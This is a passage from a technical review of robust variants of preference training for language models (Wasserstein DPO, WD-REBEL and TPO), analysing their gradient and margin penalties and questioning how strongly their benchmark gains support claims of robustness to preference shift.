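The experiments do use a squared penalty. Xu and colleagues add ρ‖g‖² to the loss of each comparison because each processor handles only a few comparisons at a time, which makes estimates of G noisy. They justify this with the inequality √x < x for x > 1, which makes the squared penalty an upper bound on the unsquared one when G exceeds 1, but the inequality reverses below 1. When training starts from the reference model, m is initially zero and ‖g‖ is β/2 times the norm of the gradient of the bracketed term in the formula for m. With β = 0.01, as in the larger experiments, ‖g‖ then exceeds 1 only if that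 norm exceeds 200.

The penalised form is a better justification because its first-order penalty is already squared. In this form, the tuned constant is a coefficient c, not a radius. Setting c = 0.01 corresponds to a weight of 25 on the transport term and an implied radius of 0.02G, which equals 0.01 only when G = 0.5.

### Results for Wasserstein DPO

The most direct test of preference shift used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on short emotional texts. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to score completions for five emotions, and generated preference labels from a reward of 0.1 × anger + 0.9 × fear. They then evaluated the trained models on rewards that put increasing weight on anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weight on anger increased. Both robust versions of DPO stayed roughly level and beat standard DPO under the shifted rewards.

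For a fixed set of completions, the average of a weighted sum of the anger and fear scores is a straight line in the weight, and the line is level when the two average scores are equal. A level line is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that training had pulled less strongly towards fear could also produce a flatter line. Runs of DPO with a larger β or fewer steps would help to show whether this explains the flatness.

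The larger experiments used LLaMA models trained on responses ranked by ArmoRM, a reward model. The table gives the best score reported for each method on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as length limits.

| Model | DPO | Wasserstein version | Kullback–Leibler version |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.62 | Not reported | 0.75 |

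The 8B experiments left out the Wasserstein version because its extra gradient computation was too demanding. Early stopping does not explain the gain at 1B, since DPO scored 0.48 after two, four and six epochs. On the other five benchmarks, the Wasserstein version stayed within 0.02 of DPO at both sizes where it was tested.

IFEval doesn't test models on a different group's preferences, so these gains are little evidence of how well the models handle preference shift. The comparison also omits the models' scores before preference training, so it is unclear whether robust training improved their ability or just reduced it less than non-robust training did.

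Jian and Yang (2026) did not reproduce the gain in a later replication in *TPO*, which trained the same 1B model on a different preference dataset. DPO scored 51.3% on IFEval and Wasserstein DPO scored 47.9%, while their averages over six benchmarks were 28.3% and 28.0%. Ordinary DPO in the same paper reached 61.5% on IFEval at 3B and 75.4% at 8B, about the same as the Wasserstein score at 3B and the Kullback–Leibler score at 8B in the table. Data and training settings can evidently change IFEval scores as much as the robust terms do.

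### An online version

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. REBEL, an online method, instead uses the current model to generate two new responses to each prompt, and a reward model scores both. It then uses least squares to fit the change in the model's log-probabilities to the difference in reward. Sahu and Wells add the gradient penalty to this loss and call the result WD-REBEL. Their implementation uses the same squared penalty on embeddings.

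In REBEL the preference signal is a number, so the adversary could shift it slightly instead of flipping it. Robustness to such shifts alone would not change the optimal weights. If R is the root-mean-square residual and the adversary may move the reward differences by a root-mean-square amount ρ, the worst-case loss is (R + ρ)², which is minimised by the same weights as R². Any effect of WD-REBEL must therefore come from shifts in the embeddings.

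Sahu and Wells prove that, for the exact worst case with log-linear policies, the squared parameter error shrinks like d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features. This improves on the √(d/n) rate of earlier robust methods. Like the theorem for Wasserstein DPO, the result does not cover the penalty.

In their clearest comparison, they train on prompts scored by ArmoRM and test on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons not used in training. A pair counts as a win if the trained model favours the preferred response more strongly than the reference model does.

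| Added term | DPO, 1B | REBEL, 1B | DPO, 8B | REBEL, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1% | 73.8% | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 73.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% | 76.9% |
| Kullback–Leibler reweighting | 74.1% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 77.3% |
| χ² reweighting | | 77.3% | | 78.0% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the gradient penalty, because within each column they differ only in that term. The gains are 1.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and the reported uncertainty of each figure is 1.2 to 1.6 points. All four gains are positive, so the penalty probably has a small real effect. But the reweighting methods contain no input gradient and do slightly better in every column, so these results are not evidence that smoothness in embedding space is especially valuable.

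### Separate radii for labels and prompts

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, sets separate radii for shifts in the mix of user groups, in the prompts and in the labels.

The label part has an exact solution. Flipping a label changes the loss from log(1 + e^(−m)) to log(1 + e^m), which is larger by exactly m. If the adversary may flip the label of each comparison with probability up to r, the worst case is

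log(1 + e^(−m)) + r × max(m, 0).

The second term is a margin penalty. The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows, whereas this loss is lowest at m = log((1 − r)/r) when r is below one half, which is 4.6 at r = 0.01. Unlike the gradient penalty, this term accounts for changed preferences directly and needs no small-radius approximation. But it discounts every confident preference at the same rate, including those that nearly everyone shares.

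TPO moves the prompts' token embeddings by gradient ascent and leaves the responses unchanged. The emotion experiments take a single step of size 0.001. As with images, training on inputs moved by one step gives nearly the same weight update as a squared gradient penalty, here with coefficient 0.0005. The objective allows much longer moves, and without the cap on length the linear theory would give one at least a thousand times as long. TPO also feeds the moved prompt to the reference model. The trained and reference models are identical when training begins, so m is zero for every prompt and its gradient is zero too.

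Jian and Yang tested TPO on the same emotional texts under four shifts. They changed the mix of six groups, replaced at most one word per prompt with a synonym, moved the weight on anger from 0.2 to 0.8, or did all three. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the four shifts.

| Training | Qwen2.5-0.5B | LLaMA-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 84.0% | 86.8% |
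| TPO, groups only | 82.7% | 87.9% |
| TPO, prompts only | 84.2% | 88.0% |
| TPO, labels only | 83.4% | 88.3% |
| TPO, all three | 85.2% | 88.7% |

Wasserstein DPO helped the Qwen model but scored below DPO on LLaMA under every shift. The prompts-only version of TPO is the closest thing to a gradient penalty in this method, and it gained 1.6 points on one model and 0.4 on the other. Individual results varied by up to about one point across the three training runs, so the 0.4-point gain could easily be noise.

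The shifts were also mild. Moving the weight from fear to anger lowered DPO's accuracy only from 86.9% to 82.9% on Qwen and from 88.8% to 86.9% on LLaMA. If the new users had wanted the opposite response in every pair, a model with 87% accuracy would have fallen to 13%.

On IFEval, TPO without its label term scored 50.8%, 63.5% and 77.6% on the three LLaMA sizes, compared with 51.3%, 61.5% and 75.4% for DPO. These runs combine the group and prompt terms, so we can't tell their effects apart.

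A sharper test of the gradient penalty would compare it with random noise on the embeddings and with DPO at several values of β, tuning each method equally. It would need data from people who actually disagree. For shifts in prompts, Jian and Yang suggest replacing perturbations of the embeddings with token substitutions or paraphrases, which would at least limit the adversary to text that someone could write.
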